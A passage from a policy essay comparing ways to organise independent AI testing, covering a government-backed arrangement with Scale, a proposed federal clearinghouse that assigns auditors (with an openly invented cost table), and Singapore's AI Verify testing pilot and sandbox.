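The arrangement let small developers take government-backed tests without using the institute's limited staff time. But developers chose whether to take the test and whether officials saw the result, so a company with a bad score could keep it private. Scale also had commercial reasons to stay on good terms with the companies whose models it might test.

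Four months later, Meta agreed to buy 49% of Scale for about $14 billion and hired its chief executive. A rival developer asked to submit an unreleased model to Scale would have had good reason to hesitate, however competent the testers were. The FCC learned late that it needed to know who owned its laboratories, and an AI agency would need to keep checking a laboratory's ownership after approving it.

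### A clearinghouse that assigns the auditors

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a system much closer to Gujarat's. A new federal clearinghouse would accredit auditing firms, supervise them and decide which firm audits which developer. Developers that opted in would pay fees to finance the system, and some of the funding would help new auditing firms get started.

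The Federation prefers this to direct government testing partly because it expects recent Supreme Court decisions to make federal agencies less independent of politicians. Under its proposal, private firms would run the tests, so politicians would have less direct influence over the results. But the government would still oversee the clearinghouse, so political pressure could affect which firms the clearinghouse accredits and where it sends them.

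Readers can compare the costs using the invented example of six developers and three authorities, assuming that all three authorities accept the clearinghouse's result.

| Invented figures, $ million | Building tests | Running tests | Giving access | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each developer tests separately for each authority | 12 | 5.4 | 3.6 | 21 |
| One shared test, run once on each model | 2 | 1.8 | 1.2 | 5 |
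| Four auditors each build a test, and one of them tests each model | 8 | 1.8 | 1.2 | 11 |

The shared test costs $5m whether officials or private auditors run it, ignoring differences in pay, efficiency and profit. Using four competing auditors raises the total by $6m, but a mistake in one firm's test no longer affects every model. If fees covered all the costs, each developer would pay about $1.8m, about half of the original $3.5m.

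The weakest part of the proposal is that developers can choose whether to join. In Gujarat, the audit was compulsory and a plant couldn't reject its auditor. A developer that expected a strict auditor could stay out of the clearinghouse, and a large one could threaten to leave and take its fees with it. The clearinghouse would then depend on its clients much as a private auditor does. Congress could prevent this by making the audits compulsory, or agencies could refuse to buy models from companies that hadn't joined.

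### Singapore's matchmaking

Singapore has tried a lighter approach, in which a public body introduces companies to private testers. In February 2025, the AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit subsidiary of the government agency IMDA, launched a pilot that matched 17 organisations that use generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms from Singapore and eight other places. They did the technical testing in March and April and published the results in May.

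The pilot tested complete applications, such as a tool for summarising documents, not just the underlying models. According to the AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems*, each application had to be in use or intended for use, and the tester had to be independent of the organisations that built and deployed it. The foundation wanted to learn how to test such products and to help create a market for outside testing, perhaps with accreditation later.

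The participants found that the right test depends heavily on what the application is for. A hospital can tolerate far fewer invented facts than a company with a customer service chatbot. Connecting a model to other data and software also adds places where something can go wrong. EDB's *Initiative by IMDA, AI Verify Foundation tests AI accuracy, trustworthiness* reports that human experts were essential at every stage, from designing the tests to interpreting the results.

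These findings show that a central laboratory could save only a limited amount on testing applications. A government can test a model once for everyone who builds on it, but it can't use one standard test to check whether a hospital's summaries leave out a patient's allergy. Private firms that specialise in particular industries seem better suited to that work.

The AI Verify Foundation's *AI Assurance Roundtable* gives the effort only as "hundreds of hours". If the 17 tests took 850 hours in total at $200 an hour (both invented figures), each would have cost $10,000. Even actual prices from the pilot could understate what later companies would pay, because a young testing firm might charge less than usual to win customers.

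Singapore followed the pilot with draft voluntary guidelines. The AI Verify Foundation's *What's next?* lists the four risks they initially covered: invented facts, undesirable content, data leaks and attacks that manipulate the model. A permanent testing programme, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, opened in July 2025. Digital Watch's *Singapore opens global sandbox to test AI responsibly* says the sandbox aims to make testing easier and connect more companies with specialist testers, using shared benchmarks instead of separate national rules.

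The sandbox could save a company time by helping it find a suitable tester, and a shared benchmark would reduce the work of designing a test. But testers in such a market still need satisfied customers, as Gujarat's auditors did. This matters more when a company wants a certificate to show a regulator than when it wants to find faults in its own product. If Singapore starts accrediting testers and other authorities rely on their reports, Singapore will need a way to check the testers' work.
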